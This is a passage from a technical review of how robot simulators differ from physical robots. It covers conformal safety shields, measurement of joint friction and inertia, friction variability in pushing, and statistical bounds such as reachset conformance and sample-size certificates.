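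The allowance is calculated by *conformal prediction* as the size that all but a chosen fraction of past prediction errors stay within. Kwon and colleagues set this fraction to 2%. Theirs is the only one of the four studies that sizes its uncertainty set from measured errors, and the set can grow when the dynamics become unfamiliar. The simplest version of the method assumes that future errors resemble past ones, which is doubtful just after a change. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that corrects the allowance as new errors arrive, so the allowance may be too small at first.

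Their theorem says that the long-run fraction of unsafe steps is at most

0.02 + 0.98 ε̄

provided that at most 2% of predictions miss by more than the allowance. Here ε̄ is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for moments when the shield finds no safe action. At ε̄ = 0.1 the bound is 11.8%, and at ε̄ = 1 it excludes nothing. The theorem gives no way to calculate ε̄ in advance, and Kwon and colleagues say that guaranteeing a value of zero would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

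The experiments compared the method with six safe reinforcement learning algorithms, using three seeds and 100 test runs per policy. These baselines received the true parameter values. Outside the training range, two of them remained fairly safe but earned little reward, and the others varied widely. Combining the shield with a training penalty on unsafe actions came close to the best results for both safety and reward. Knowing the exact friction and mass evidently doesn't help much if the policy has never learned what to do with such values. The shield's rule still makes sense outside the range because it uses the distance to an obstacle, which means the same thing at any friction.

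The comparison has two weaknesses. The harder test also added obstacles, so it doesn't separate the effect of new dynamics from that of a more crowded scene. The shielded policy also benefited from prediction functions trained beforehand on a million extra transitions. The shield added modest overhead, however. It activated in 7 to 29% of steps and made each run 5 to 45% longer.

### The same contact model in training and testing

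All these experiments change the simulator's parameters but not its equations. Both versions calculate contact forces by the same rule and use the same numerical integrator. If the training box includes the test values, the coverage assumption holds exactly and the residual mismatch is zero. The experiments are therefore a fair test of how well a method handles wrong parameter values, but they cannot test how it handles a real joint that sticks or a motor that responds late.

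An experiment can also fail to expose a bad policy when both simulations share a contact model. For example, a policy may gain speed by vibrating a foot against the floor in a way that only the simulator's softened contacts allow. It may keep its high score when the experimenter changes friction and mass, because the contacts are still softened, and then fail completely on a real floor.

Added noise is a poor substitute for missing effects such as stiction and delay. Satheesh and colleagues also replaced up to half of the robot's actions with random ones, and Cui and colleagues ran a similar test on Cartpole. Random replacements are independent from step to step, but stiction acts every time the joint stops and a delay affects every command, so both push the robot off course consistently. A test in a second physics engine would be harder to pass because the engines handle contact differently,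 but it would still miss any error they share.

An experimenter who knows the shift could check the bounds. In a simulator without noise, the Wasserstein distance between two versions can be calculated by running each for one step. The experimenter could then insert that distance into the bounds on return and compare the result with the measured loss. The score tables in the studies of IWOCS, DR-SAC and the growing radius list parameter changes and the resulting scores but not this distance, so readers can't tell from them how loose the bounds are for a trained policy.

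## Measurements of friction, actuators and contact on physical robots

All the bounds so far used limits chosen in advance, such as 0.1 to 0.3 N·m for a joint's friction. For a real robot, engineers have to get these limits from data sheets, design drawings, bench tests or recorded motion. These sources give much better limits for some quantities than for others, and some quantities have no single fixed value.

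### Data sheets and drawings

*Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) lists the weights, link lengths, and highest torque and speed of each joint for three four-legged robots, ANYmal, Tytan and Minimal, but gives no friction, damping or delay. ANYmal's gear ratio and its motor's torque per ampere are confidential. According to *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, the maker of Mini Pi, a small biped, publishes no inertia or friction values that a simulator could use directly. Many simulator models leave such values at their defaults.

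Drawings are more reliable for mass than for inertia. Bjelonic and colleagues weighed Tytan's thigh and found it 4.5% heavier than its computer model. They then let it swing from a pivot and timed it. If a pendulum has mass m, its centre of mass is a distance r from the pivot, and it swings f times a second, its inertia about the centre of mass is

I = m g r / (2πf)² − m r²

With m = 3.775 kg, r = 0.30 m and f = 0.82 Hz, this gives 0.418 − 0.340 ≈ 0.079 kg·m², more than three times the 0.023 in the drawings. But the result is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so an error of 0.03 Hz in the frequency changes it by about 0.03 kg·m². The range within one standard deviation runs from two to nearly five times the drawings' value. A 5% limit would have been far too narrow for this thigh's inertia, although it would have been right for its mass.

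### Bench tests of single joints

When a motor turns at a steady speed on a test bench, none of its torque goes into acceleration, so its torque equals the friction torque. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* points out that most benches work this way and therefore don't measure how the motor behaves when its speed changes quickly.

Measuring inertia requires a varying torque. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) compares the torque sent to an actuator with the resulting speed over a range of frequencies. Damping mainly determines the response to slow changes in torque, inertia determines how quickly the response weakens as the changes get faster, and delay makes the speed lag behind the torque. The fit gave an inertia of 0.0162 kg·m², a damping of 0.0972 N·m·s/rad and a delay of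 3 ms. Damping and inertia matter equally at 0.0972/0.0162 = 6 rad/s, or about one cycle per second. A test at much lower frequencies would measure the damping well but reveal little about the inertia.

*Rigid vs compliant contact* (2017) describes a test bench for the joints of the humanoid SURENA III and a model with one constant each for inertia, viscous friction (which grows with speed) and Coulomb friction. The bench had no torque sensor at the gearbox output, so the model omits friction that depends on load. This can matter in harmonic drives, the compact high-ratio gears used in many humanoids and arms. *UKF-Based Sensor Fusion for Joint-Torque Sensorless Humanoid Robots* (2024) reports that friction in these gears dissipates a large part of the motor's torque. *Learning-based adaption of robotic friction models* (2023) reports that this friction depends strongly on temperature and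 also on load, which changes with the arm's posture. A coefficient measured on an unloaded joint may therefore be wrong when the same joint holds an arm out straight.

Friction also changes with speed in a way that two coefficients can't describe. *Identification of Motor Parameters on Coupled Joints* (2019) found that a Stribeck model fitted the measurements best. In this model, friction is high near rest, falls as lubricant separates the surfaces, and then rises again as speed increases further.

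### PACE: fitting a whole robot to 20 seconds of motion

Bjelonic and colleagues' method, PACE (Precise Adaptation through Continuous Evolution), does not require taking the robot apart. They hang the robot in the air and move all its joints at once, with commands that sweep from slow to fast, while the joints' own encoders record the motion. About 20 seconds of data are enough.

The model of each joint is

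I_a θ̈ + d θ̇ = P (θ_goal − θ + b) − D θ̇ − τ_f

where P and D are the known gains of the joint's controller. The fit has to find four numbers per joint: the armature I_a (mostly the inertia of the motor's rotor as felt through the gears), the viscous damping d, the Coulomb friction τ_f and a constant error b in the joint's angle. All joints share one further unknown, the delay between a command and its effect. A robot with n joints therefore has 4n + 1 parameters, or 49 for a typical four-legged robot.

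To fit the parameters, the computer runs 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different parameter values, and sends them the recorded commands. It scores each copy by the average squared difference between its joint angles and those of the real robot. An evolutionary search then draws new values around those of the best copies and repeats the process. This takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

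The legs must not touch anything, because the robot can't measure the contact forces. On the ground, the body would also add 10 to 100 times the leg joints' own inertia, which would hide their dynamics. The controller gains have to be low, because a stiff controller makes the joint follow its command so closely that inertia and damping hardly affect its motion.

Bjelonic and colleagues checked the method on one of Tytan's hip motors, whose inertia they could calculate from its parts. They attached a 503 g mass at different distances to change the inertia by known amounts. The fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value for the bare motor, 6% with the mounting arm and 15% with the added mass. For the single joint used throughout this report, a 15% error in inertia would change the next speed by at most 0.021 rad/s at 2 N·m, compared with 0.09 rad/s for the original limits.

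That accuracy applied only with the motor's built-in corrections for friction and cogging switched off. Switching them on raised the fitted inertia by 0.0081 kg·m², about half the inertia of the bare motor, in every test. The corrections made the motor respond as if its parts were heavier, so an engineer who updates the firmware may have to measure this apparent inertia again.

On the complete robot, the fit gave one hip joint an armature of 0.106 kg·m², about four times what the bench test implied. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute much of the excess to the thigh, whose inertia is higher than the drawings indicate. The thigh's inertia is fixed in the fit, so the motor's armature increases to make up the difference. This works for the recorded motion, but a heavier thigh would also affect the neighbouring joints, while a larger armature doesn't.

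### Walking with the fitted values

The strongest test of PACE compared three walking policies on ANYmal, trained with the same rewards but different models of the joints. The policy trained without an actuator model failed after about three seconds of walking forward, and a crane caught the robot. The policy trained with PACE walked at about 0.85 m/s when told to walk at 1 m/s. A policy trained with an *actuator network*, a neural network that predicts joint torque, did equally well. The original actuator network needed about four minutes of data from torque sensors, which many robots don't have.

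Tytan followed its commands more closely, averaging 0.98 m/s on a running track, and covered 6.1 km on one charge. ANYmal covered 4.1 km and used 32% less energy per metre than in an earlier study. This saving can't all be attributed to PACE, because the earlier robot was an older model, the day was 16 °C warmer and the new policy had a different reward for saving energy. Minimal, which weighs 4 kg, climbed 20 stairs in 46 seconds. Bjelonic and colleagues used PACE on ten other robots but report detailed results only for these three.

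None of the policies was trained with randomized joint dynamics, but the training did include random pushes and random ground friction. The trials therefore support using single best estimates for the joints but not for the ground. The random pushes may also have made the policies more tolerant of small errors in the joint model.

ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but only 3 m/s in reality because its battery could not supply more than 32 A. The 49 parameters do not capture this current limit, and no value of friction or inertia would have predicted it.

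PACE also gives a single value for each parameter, without a range, so it doesn't by itself provide the limits that a bound needs. The bench errors of 2 to 15% are a rough guide to those limits for inertia. Bjelonic and colleagues did not check damping and friction the same way because that would have needed special equipment.

### Fitting by gradients

An evolutionary search needs only a score for each simulated run. A *differentiable simulator* also calculates how the score would change with each parameter, so a computer can adjust thousands of parameters at once. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2025) used one to fit the armature, friction and damping of a motor from the Mini Pi biped in *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification*. They clamped the motor to a table and had it swing a rod of known mass. On new motions, the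 fitted model's squared error was about an eighth of the squared error with friction and damping set to zero.

They then trained one walking policy with each model and ran each policy on the robot ten times, for seven seconds per run. The fitted model increased the average distance walked from 1.12 to 1.64 m and reduced unwanted turning from 109 to 27 degrees. This improvement was fairly easy to achieve, because the other model left out friction, which every real motor has, and neither policy had randomized training.

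*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, a 2026 study by the same group, repeats these walking results and adds a harder comparison on a motor with a 210:1 gearbox. Each model predicted ten seconds of motion from only the starting state and the commands.

| Model of the motor | Fitted to | Average error in angle (milliradians) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Torque on a test bench | 14.20 |
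| Three parameters, evolutionary search | Recorded motion | 8.73 |
| Three parameters, gradients | Recorded motion | 8.73 |
| Neural network, about 1,200 parameters | Recorded motion | 7.54 |
| Learned correction to the command | Recorded motion | 7.17 |
| Any torque at every step | The test motion itself | 2.86 |

Although the bench data came from direct torque measurements, they led to the largest error, probably because most were taken at steady speeds. With three parameters, gradient-based search was neither more accurate nor faster than evolutionary search. Increasing the number of parameters from three to 1,200 reduced the error by only 14%.

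The torques in the last row were chosen using the real joint's measured motion, so the row isn't a usable model. It does show that the simulated joint could have followed the real one much more closely with the right torques. Most of the three-parameter model's remaining error therefore seems to come from its torque formula. This error is residual mismatch in the sense used earlier.

### Matching distributions of joint readings

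A simulator is harder to fit to a walking robot than to a motor on a table, because a small difference at the first step can put the simulated and real robots in different places a few seconds later, even if their dynamics are almost the same. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) therefore ignore the order of the readings. They compare the distributions of each joint's angles, speeds and commands in simulation and reality, using the average of the Wasserstein distances.

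The first test used a simulated Go2, a small four-legged robot, with known friction and armature. With strong torque noise and timing errors, comparing the distributions of the readings gave an average parameter error of 18.7%. Comparing the same readings moment by moment gave 86.3%, and adding exact measurements of the body's position and speed reduced this only to 37.8%. With weak noise, the distribution comparison was about as accurate as the moment-by-moment comparison with exact body measurements, with errors of 8.0% and 7.3%. The averages include some large errors, such as 47% for calf joint friction under strong noise.

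They then added a spring to one simulated leg. No values of friction and armature can reproduce the effect of a spring, and the fit was so poor that retraining on it made the policy worse. A small neural network that added a correction to the joint's torque solved the problem. The same kind of network gave no improvement when only friction and armature were wrong, so a more flexible model evidently helps only when the simpler one can't represent the error.

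With a spring tied to its leg, a physical Go2 running the original policy drifted more than 2 m off course in four-second trials and could not walk sideways in one direction. After Dao and Fern fitted the torque correction to 64 four-second recordings and retrained the policy, the worst drift was about 0.4 m.

This method compares the distributions of joint angles, speeds and commands under one policy. The bounds instead require a distance between the distributions of next states that follow from the same state and action. Two joints that swing equally far and equally fast, but with different delays, have identical distributions of angles, speeds and commands, yet their transition distributions can be far apart.

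### Two thousand identical pushes

The methods above assume that the right values exist and stay the same. Some of the best evidence on this assumption comes from a robot at MIT that pushed steel objects across flat surfaces. *Latest Datasets and Technologies Presented in the Workshop on Grasping and Manipulation* (2016) describes the original experiments, which varied the surface, the object's shape, and the position, direction, speed and acceleration of the push.

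Bauza and Rodriguez (2017), in *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, tested more than 300 different pushes and repeated each one 100 times. The standard deviation of the outcome was between 10 and 40% of the movement. Some pushes were up to ten times as variable as others, and a few led to several clusters of outcomes. The motion-tracking system was too precise for sensor noise to explain this variation. A single noise level σ, as in the earlier calculations, would be too large for some of these pushes and too small for others.

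In a longer test, the robot made the same 15 cm push 2,000 times on each of four surfaces. Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, found that much of the variation was not random. After every push, the robot dragged the block back to the middle of the table by a ring without resetting its angle, so the next push was the same relative to the block but went in a different direction across the table. The table's friction depended on that direction. Wood grain or microscopic ridges, for example, can make sliding harder one way than the other.

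Ma and Rodriguez fitted a curve that predicts the outcome from the block's starting angle. The table shows how much variation remained.

| Surface | Spread in rotation | After allowing for starting angle | Spread in distance | After allowing for starting angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood | 4.7° | 2.1° | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm |
| Polyurethane | 4.5° | 1.1° | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm |
| ABS plastic | 3.2° | 3.0° | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm |
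| Delrin plastic | 1.3° | 1.3° | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm |

The distances are for the larger of the two components of the block's movement. The starting angle explains more than 80% of the variance in both rotation and distance on plywood and polyurethane, but almost none of the variance in rotation on the two plastics. Ma and Rodriguez attribute the remaining variance mainly to wear, because the robot had pushed the block over the same spots hundreds of times.

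The way the robot collected the data caused that repetition. On three of the surfaces, each cycle of pushing and dragging turned the block towards certain angles, where it stayed for long periods. On ABS, the block stayed near one angle for about 150 pushes, then moved to another and stayed there for the rest of the recording. The recordings therefore contain many pushes in a few directions and few in the others. The small spread on Delrin may partly reflect this, so it could be too optimistic as a limit for every direction.

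### What direction does to a bound with one coefficient

Most simulators use a single friction coefficient μ for a pair of surfaces, so friction equals μ times the normal force and always points opposite to the motion. Ma and Rodriguez replace this with an ellipse centred slightly off zero, so both the size and the direction of the force depend on which way the block slides.

Their fitted ellipse for plywood can be used to test a bound. For a block that slides freely without turning, the friction coefficient along its path lies between about 0.22 and 0.29, depending on direction. An engineer who measured it in every direction might choose 0.25 as the nominal value and those extremes as limits. The block's velocity could then be wrong by up to about 0.004 m/s after 0.01 s.

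But the same ellipse also produces a sideways force of up to 0.05 times the block's weight. This force alone changes the velocity by about 0.005 m/s in the same time. The real block can therefore violate the bound even though its friction coefficient stays within the measured range.

Widening the range doesn't restore coverage, because a simulator with one coefficient doesn't push the block sideways at any value. The engineer can use the ellipse, which has five parameters instead of one, or add a separate term for residual mismatch. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.005 m/s would also include the real block.

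Random noise is a poor substitute for the sideways force, as it was for stiction, because the error would accumulate if a robot always pushed in the same direction.

### Heat, battery voltage and wear

Robot joints warm up as they work, which changes their friction. Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026), in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, cite an earlier finding that a temperature difference of 50 K changes friction parameters by 40 to 60%. In their own tests, the grease in a large robot gearbox warmed from about 20 to 50 °C. If friction changes in proportion to the temperature difference, this warming would change it by 24 to 36%.

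Standard industrial robots have no temperature sensor in the gearbox grease, and in one test the housing was about 10 K cooler than the grease. Bauer and colleagues therefore estimate the grease temperature from the housing temperature and the heat produced by friction. Their estimates were off by 1.3 K on average, which corresponds to a friction error of only 1 or 2%. Knowing the temperature could thus narrow the bounds on friction considerably, provided that someone has measured how each gearbox's friction changes with temperature.

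Legged robots can get much hotter. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, trained a walking policy for a Go2 in a simulator fitted with PACE. With a 5 kg payload, the robot shut down after 19 minutes because a motor overheated, which happens at about 86 °C. A 20-second recording is too short to show this heating, and PACE assumes that temperature has little effect during the recording.

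Battery voltage can drop within a single movement. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to jump up to monkey bars and swing along them. During the jump, the battery voltage fell from a nominal 51 V to 34.7 V. Their simulator lowers the voltage as the total torque of all the joints rises, then reduces each motor's maximum torque and speed in proportion to the voltage. At 34.7 V, both limits are 32% below their nominal values.

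Without this model, the jump drew enough current to cut the robot's power. When training included the model and penalized low voltage, no trial had a power cut. The arms' torque limits therefore depend on how hard the legs are working, and are lowest when the robot is working hardest. A fixed range for each motor's strength can cover the drop, but using one means assuming that every motor might be weak all the time.

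There is less evidence about wear. Bjelonic and colleagues say that one set of fitted values works for different ANYmal robots, although wear and firmware may leave small differences. Aljalbout and colleagues note that wear can change stiffness and backlash, which simulators typically leave out. None of these studies measured how a joint's friction changes over months of use, so engineers have little basis for choosing a limit on that change.

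A bound on one step holds for each parameter value separately, so unlike Chen and colleagues' guarantees for domain randomization, it remains true if friction drifts within its limits.

### Different values that fit the same data

Even when the parameters stay constant, a recording may not be enough to identify them. As the earlier doubling example showed, free motion alone can't determine the scale of a joint's inertia, damping and controller gains, so Bjelonic and colleagues treat the gains as known. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* fits the gains and the armature together, which is possible because the motor moves a known load that sets the scale.

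That study repeated its fit 25 times from different starting points, and the results agreed to within 1%. This shows that the search reliably finds the same answer from the same data, but the armature estimate could still be off by more than 1%. The spread between the runs would therefore be a poor choice of parameter limits.

The same problem affects models of heat. Ségas and colleagues note that multiplying every heat source, heat capacity and rate of heat loss by the same factor leaves the model's temperatures unchanged. They fixed the scale by measuring the robot's electrical power. Their model then predicted motor temperatures to within about 1 °C in 12 new runs, some of them on a second robot. When they fitted the model to temperatures alone, its parameters drifted to physically impossible values and its predictions got worse.

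PACE fitted damping values from 0.17 to 0.83 N·m·s/rad for the four hip joints that swing Tytan's legs forward, although the joints are of the same type and have similar fitted armatures. The controller adds its own damping with a gain of 2, so the total varies only from 2.17 to 2.83. The recording mostly constrains this total, so the fivefold difference in fitted joint damping could be real or partly an artefact of the fit.

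The fivefold difference matters little as long as the robot keeps the same controller. If a new policy commanded torque directly, the controller's damping would disappear and the difference would have its full effect. An engineer can account for this by keeping every parameter set that fits the recording about equally well and calculating how much their predicted next states differ under the new policy. Taking a separate range for each parameter would include combinations that don't fit the recording, while using only the best fit would hide the uncertainty.

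## Bounds fitted to recorded transitions of the real robot

An engineer can measure the simulator's prediction error directly instead of deriving a bound from limits on friction, gain and payload. While the robot runs, a computer records each state, the command and the next state. The simulator predicts the next state from the same state and command, and the engineer compares this prediction with the recorded next state. The difference includes the effects of stiction, backlash, delay and anything else that no parameter value can reproduce, so a bound on it doesn't need the coverage assumption. The recordings do have to resemble the situations in which the robot will later work.

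### How many transitions a bound needs

Suppose the engineer records N transitions, drawn independently from some distribution of states and commands, and uses the largest error as the bound. The bound covers less than a fraction 1 − ε of new transitions only if all N recorded errors happened to fall within a range whose total probability is below 1 − ε. The chance of that is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. So the largest recorded error covers at least 1 − ε of new transitions with confidence

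1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

At 95% confidence, the engineer needs about 3/ε transitions for a coverage of 1 − ε: 299 for 99%, 598 for 99.5% and 2,995 for 99.9%. These numbers are the same for one joint and a humanoid because the argument depends only on the size of each error.

The formula places no limit on the errors outside the covered fraction. If a robot's foot slips once in a thousand steps, a recording of 600 steps has a 55% chance of containing no slips, and the bound then reflects only steps without slips.

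*Conformal prediction*, which Kwon and colleagues used in the obstacle shield described earlier, uses ranks instead. A new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1 among all the errors, so the probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest recorded error is at least k/(N + 1). For the largest of 600 recorded errors, this gives 99.8%. This is higher than 99.5% because it is an average over all the recordings the engineer might have made, while the 99.5% figure holds for 95% of them. Choosing a k below N discards the most extreme errors, which makes the bound smaller and less dependent on one unlucky sample.

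### Small wheeled robots and a quadruped

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, used the largest of N errors on two kinds of physical robot. One was a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a test arena at Georgia Tech, and the other was a quadruped. The nominal model for both is a point that moves forward at the commanded speed v and turns at the commanded rate ω:

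x′ = x + v cos θ Δt

y′ = y + v sin θ Δt

θ′ = θ + ω Δt

The quadruped's own walking controller turns these two commands into leg motions a thousand times a second. The model predicts only where the body will be 0.1 s later, so its error includes any effect of the leg motions on the body that the model doesn't capture.

Independent samples take some effort to collect on a real robot, because each transition starts where the previous one ended. Akella and colleagues sent the robot to a random point, stopped it within 0.1 m of that point, and gave it a random command. They held the command for 50 steps on the Robotarium and for one second on the quadruped, so that the next sample would start from an unrelated place.

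They collected 2,400 errors on the Robotarium, and the largest of the first 600 was 0.198. At least 99.5% of all 2,400 errors were below that value, as the formula predicts. This is a weak test, since a correct formula should pass it 95% of the time and a slightly wrong one would often pass too. For the quadruped, they collected 100 errors, enough for 97% coverage at 95% confidence, but did not run this test.

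### A gap larger than the motion

The Robotarium commands never exceed 0.2 m/s and π rad/s, so in one step of 0.033 s the robot can move at most 0.0066 m and turn at most 0.10 rad. A gap of 0.198 is nearly twice that whole motion. If the robot followed its commands, a model that always predicted no movement would have a smaller error.

Akella and colleagues don't explain the size of the gap. A late response could account for about half of it if the robot starts from rest. Noise in the measured heading could account for more, as could an error that built up over several of the 50 steps each command lasted.

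The number also has no unit, because it combines errors in metres with errors in radians. It could come from a heading error of 11 degrees, a position error of 20 cm (thirty times the largest commanded step), or smaller errors in both.

The choice matters because Akella and colleagues then add the gap to the model as a random disturbance, drawn at every step uniformly from all those of size 0.198 or less. Taken literally, this lets a robot with a top speed of 0.2 m/s move at up to 6 m/s. A typical disturbance shifts the robot by about 9 cm along each axis, and the controller can correct less than 1 cm of that per step, while the obstacles stand in cells 40 cm wide. No controller could steer reliably under those conditions, yet the chosen one succeeded in at least 99% of simulated scenarios. The simulation probably used a different scale or a longer step than the paper gives.

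### From the gap to a verified controller

For each robot, Akella and colleagues tried at least ten controllers in simulation until one passed. A Robotarium scenario had ten fixed obstacles, three goals and three other moving robots, and a quadruped scenario had five obstacles and one goal. The sample-size formula applies to whole scenarios as well as single steps, so 300 successes in a row support a success rate of at least 99% at 95% confidence.

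They then ran the chosen controllers on the physical robots without tuning them. All 40 further runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the quadruped succeeded. By the same formula, these runs alone support success rates of at least 93% and 74%, respectively, and any higher bound depends on the simulation.

According to the abstract, the controllers have an arbitrarily high probability of behaving safely on hardware, but the body of the paper claims only that a controller verified in simulation "should likely" be safe there. The proof shows only that the real next state usually lies within the allowed disturbance. The simulation draws a new random disturbance at every step, so a controller that passes could still fail under a steady error of the same size, such as the pull of one worn wheel.

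### Enclosing whole recordings

*Reachset conformance* checks predictions over many steps. The engineer adds unknown disturbances to the model:

x′ = A x + B u + w

y = C x + v

Here x is the state, u the command and y the sensor reading. The disturbance w can take any value in a set W, and the measurement error v any value in a set V. The *reachable set* at each time step contains every reading that allowed values of w and v could produce. A model is reachset-conformant if every recorded reading lies inside the reachable set for its time step. The engineer looks for the smallest W and V that make the model conformant.

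*Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) turns this search into a linear program, which a computer solves within seconds. It builds W and V as sums of line segments with fixed directions and adjustable lengths, so the size of every reachable set and the conditions for enclosing the data are linear in those lengths.

Liu and colleagues fitted their bounds to recordings of a physical six-joint Schunk arm, using 33 minutes of random motions sampled every 4 ms. The arm ran under the computed-torque control described earlier. They treated every sampling instant as the start of a new recording, which gave 497,880 test cases per joint. These test cases overlap heavily, so the sample-size formula doesn't apply, and they claim conformance only with the data they recorded.

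They compared models of increasing detail. The observer is the program that estimates the joint's speed from its angle readings, and the delay is one sampling step in each direction between the controller and the arm. The table gives their results for the first joint.

| Model includes | Total size of reachable sets | Allowed error in acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint only | 0.0322 | 2.20 |
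| Joint and observer | 0.0032 | 1.73 |
| Joint and delay | 0.0025 | 1.78 |
| Joint, observer and delay | 0.0022 | 0.76 |

Adding the missing equations shrank the reachable sets by a factor of 15. The allowed error in acceleration fell by about two thirds, but the allowed error in the rate at which the angle changes more than doubled. The fit also depends on how the engineer estimates the joint's starting speed, because W and V must also cover any error in that estimate. Liu and colleagues got smaller sets when they estimated speed by filtering the whole recording afterwards than when they used the estimates made during the run.

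All four models enclose every recording. If an engineer leaves out the delay, the linear program fits a larger disturbance to compensate, and its output does not indicate that an equation is missing.

### Recordings with an impact

Most bounds derived from parameters fail at an impact. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) model free motion with one set of linear equations and contact with another, which treats the surface as a spring and damper. When the robot touches or leaves the surface, the model switches equations and adds a disturbance from a separate set of disturbances used only for these switches. An outer search adjusts the physical parameters, including the heights at which contact begins and ends, and a linear program finds the smallest disturbance sets for each choice.

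They cut every recording at the moment the model predicts contact, so that they can fit each set of equations separately. If the real robot touches the surface a few milliseconds earlier, its first contact forces fall in the part assigned to free motion, and the allowances there have to grow to cover them. Timing errors may therefore make the allowances larger than the physics requires.

The recordings cover two modular arms, each with three joints, that reach at most 76 and 104 cm. Each arm hit a rigid plane at seven vertical speeds between 0.1 and 0.25 m/s, five times per speed. Even if these 35 recordings per arm were independent samples of future use and the model had a single adjustable size, they would support only about 92% coverage at 95% confidence. They provide no statistical evidence about an impact at 0.4 m/s.

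### Guarantees for unseen recordings

A model that encloses every recorded motion may still fail to enclose some new ones. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) prove a guarantee on how often a model will enclose new motions, for three kinds of conformance. Their method also works with nonlinear models.

A pendulum example shows why reachset conformance can be too weak. The pendulum hangs at rest until one unknown kick turns it by an angle of either a or −a, where it stays for the next two readings. The reachable set at each of those steps contains both a and −a. A recording that jumped from a to −a would therefore pass the test, although no single run of the model could produce it. *Trace conformance* excludes this by requiring one run of the model to match the whole sequence of readings. *Simulation conformance*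 also requires the model to match every measured state.

For each kind, a linear program again finds the smallest sets. If the model has d adjustable sizes and n independent recordings, the expected share of new recordings that it covers is at least

1 − d / (n + 1)

With d = 1, this is the conformal value for the largest error. A second bound gives the confidence for any chosen coverage, and with d = 1 it reduces to the sample-size formula above. For the pendulum with five sizes, 500 recordings give 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%, and 98% coverage at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings. Each recording lasts several steps, so the guarantee accounts for errors that build up over those steps.

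The real-robot test used published measurements of a KUKA KR300, a large industrial arm. Lützow and colleagues smoothed the signals, kept one reading every 0.1 s and cut the data into half-second windows. With 200 windows and seven adjustable sizes, the lower bound on expected coverage is about 97%, and the fitted models covered about 98% of unseen windows.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The unseen windows came from the same 34 trajectories as the fitted ones, at other random starting times, so the test didn't include any new motions. Also, the guarantee applies to the smoothed signals, and smoothing can hide a short jolt.

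Friction was a problem here too, because in the model used by Lützow and colleagues it reverses steeply as a joint passes through zero speed. The method has to enclose the error of replacing that curve with a straight line. For the simulation-conformant model of the arm, this enclosure grew without limit over several steps, so they could report multi-step coverage for that model only in its linearized form.

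They also compared their method with split conformal prediction, which fits the sets on some recordings and then rescales them on the rest. On a simulated quadrotor, their method covered at least 90% of new recordings in all 50 repetitions, while the conformal version fell below that in up to 12 of them. But they had set aside only 12 of the 200 recordings for rescaling, the fewest that would match the expected coverage of their own method. A conformal bound based on the 93rd smallest of 100 errors has about the same expected coverage as one based on the largest of 12, but its coverage varies less than half as much from one data set to the next. The conformal version's failures therefore reflect the small number of recordings used for rescaling more than a general weakness of conformal prediction.

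### Functions that bound the gap at every state

A single bound such as 0.198 must hold everywhere in the arena, including where the model is least accurate. A *simulation-gap function* γ(x, u) gives a separate bound for each state and command, so a planner can be conservative only where the model is poor. Earlier work built γ as a weighted sum of functions that the engineer chose in advance. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network instead, because badly chosen functions can make the bound much too large.

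They compare the two models at a grid of states and commands and train the network so that its output is at least as large as the difference at every grid point. Between grid points, they rely on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the difference and the network's output can change, and they use a fixed margin to cover that change.

The main example is a robot whose wheels let it drive sideways. The equation adds 0.3 s times the commanded velocity to the position. The largest value of γ on the grid was 0.11 m in one direction and 0.08 m in the other. The constants in the paper give a margin of about 0.20 m for points between the grid points. The total bound can therefore reach 0.31 m, which is more than the 0.30 m the robot moves per step at its top speed of 1 m/s.

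Most of the margin comes from the network, which Sangeerth and Jagtap allowed to change by up to 10 m per unit of state or command. A constant bound of 0.11 m doesn't vary with state or command, so its margin would be only about 0.02 m and its total 0.13 m. In this example, that total is smaller than the network's bound at every grid point, because the network's margin alone is 0.20 m.

Two further problems limit the guarantee. Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate the Lipschitz constant of the difference from samples, which can miss the place where the difference changes fastest. More importantly, they compare the equation only with simulators: Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator, and, in a second example, PyBullet. An engineer would still have to add the unknown difference between Gazebo and the physical robot to the bound. Collecting the same data on hardware would take more than four years, because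 a square grid that fine has about 470 million combinations of state and command, and each takes 0.3 s.

### Certificates for whole runs

An engineer who only needs a robot's failure rate can count failed runs instead of analyzing single steps. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) uses such counts to bound the failure probability for any controller and any simulator with random variation. If k of n simulated runs fail, the upper limit is the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures in n runs would happen at least 5% of the time. With no failures in 300 runs, the limit is 1.0%, and with one failure it is 1.6%.

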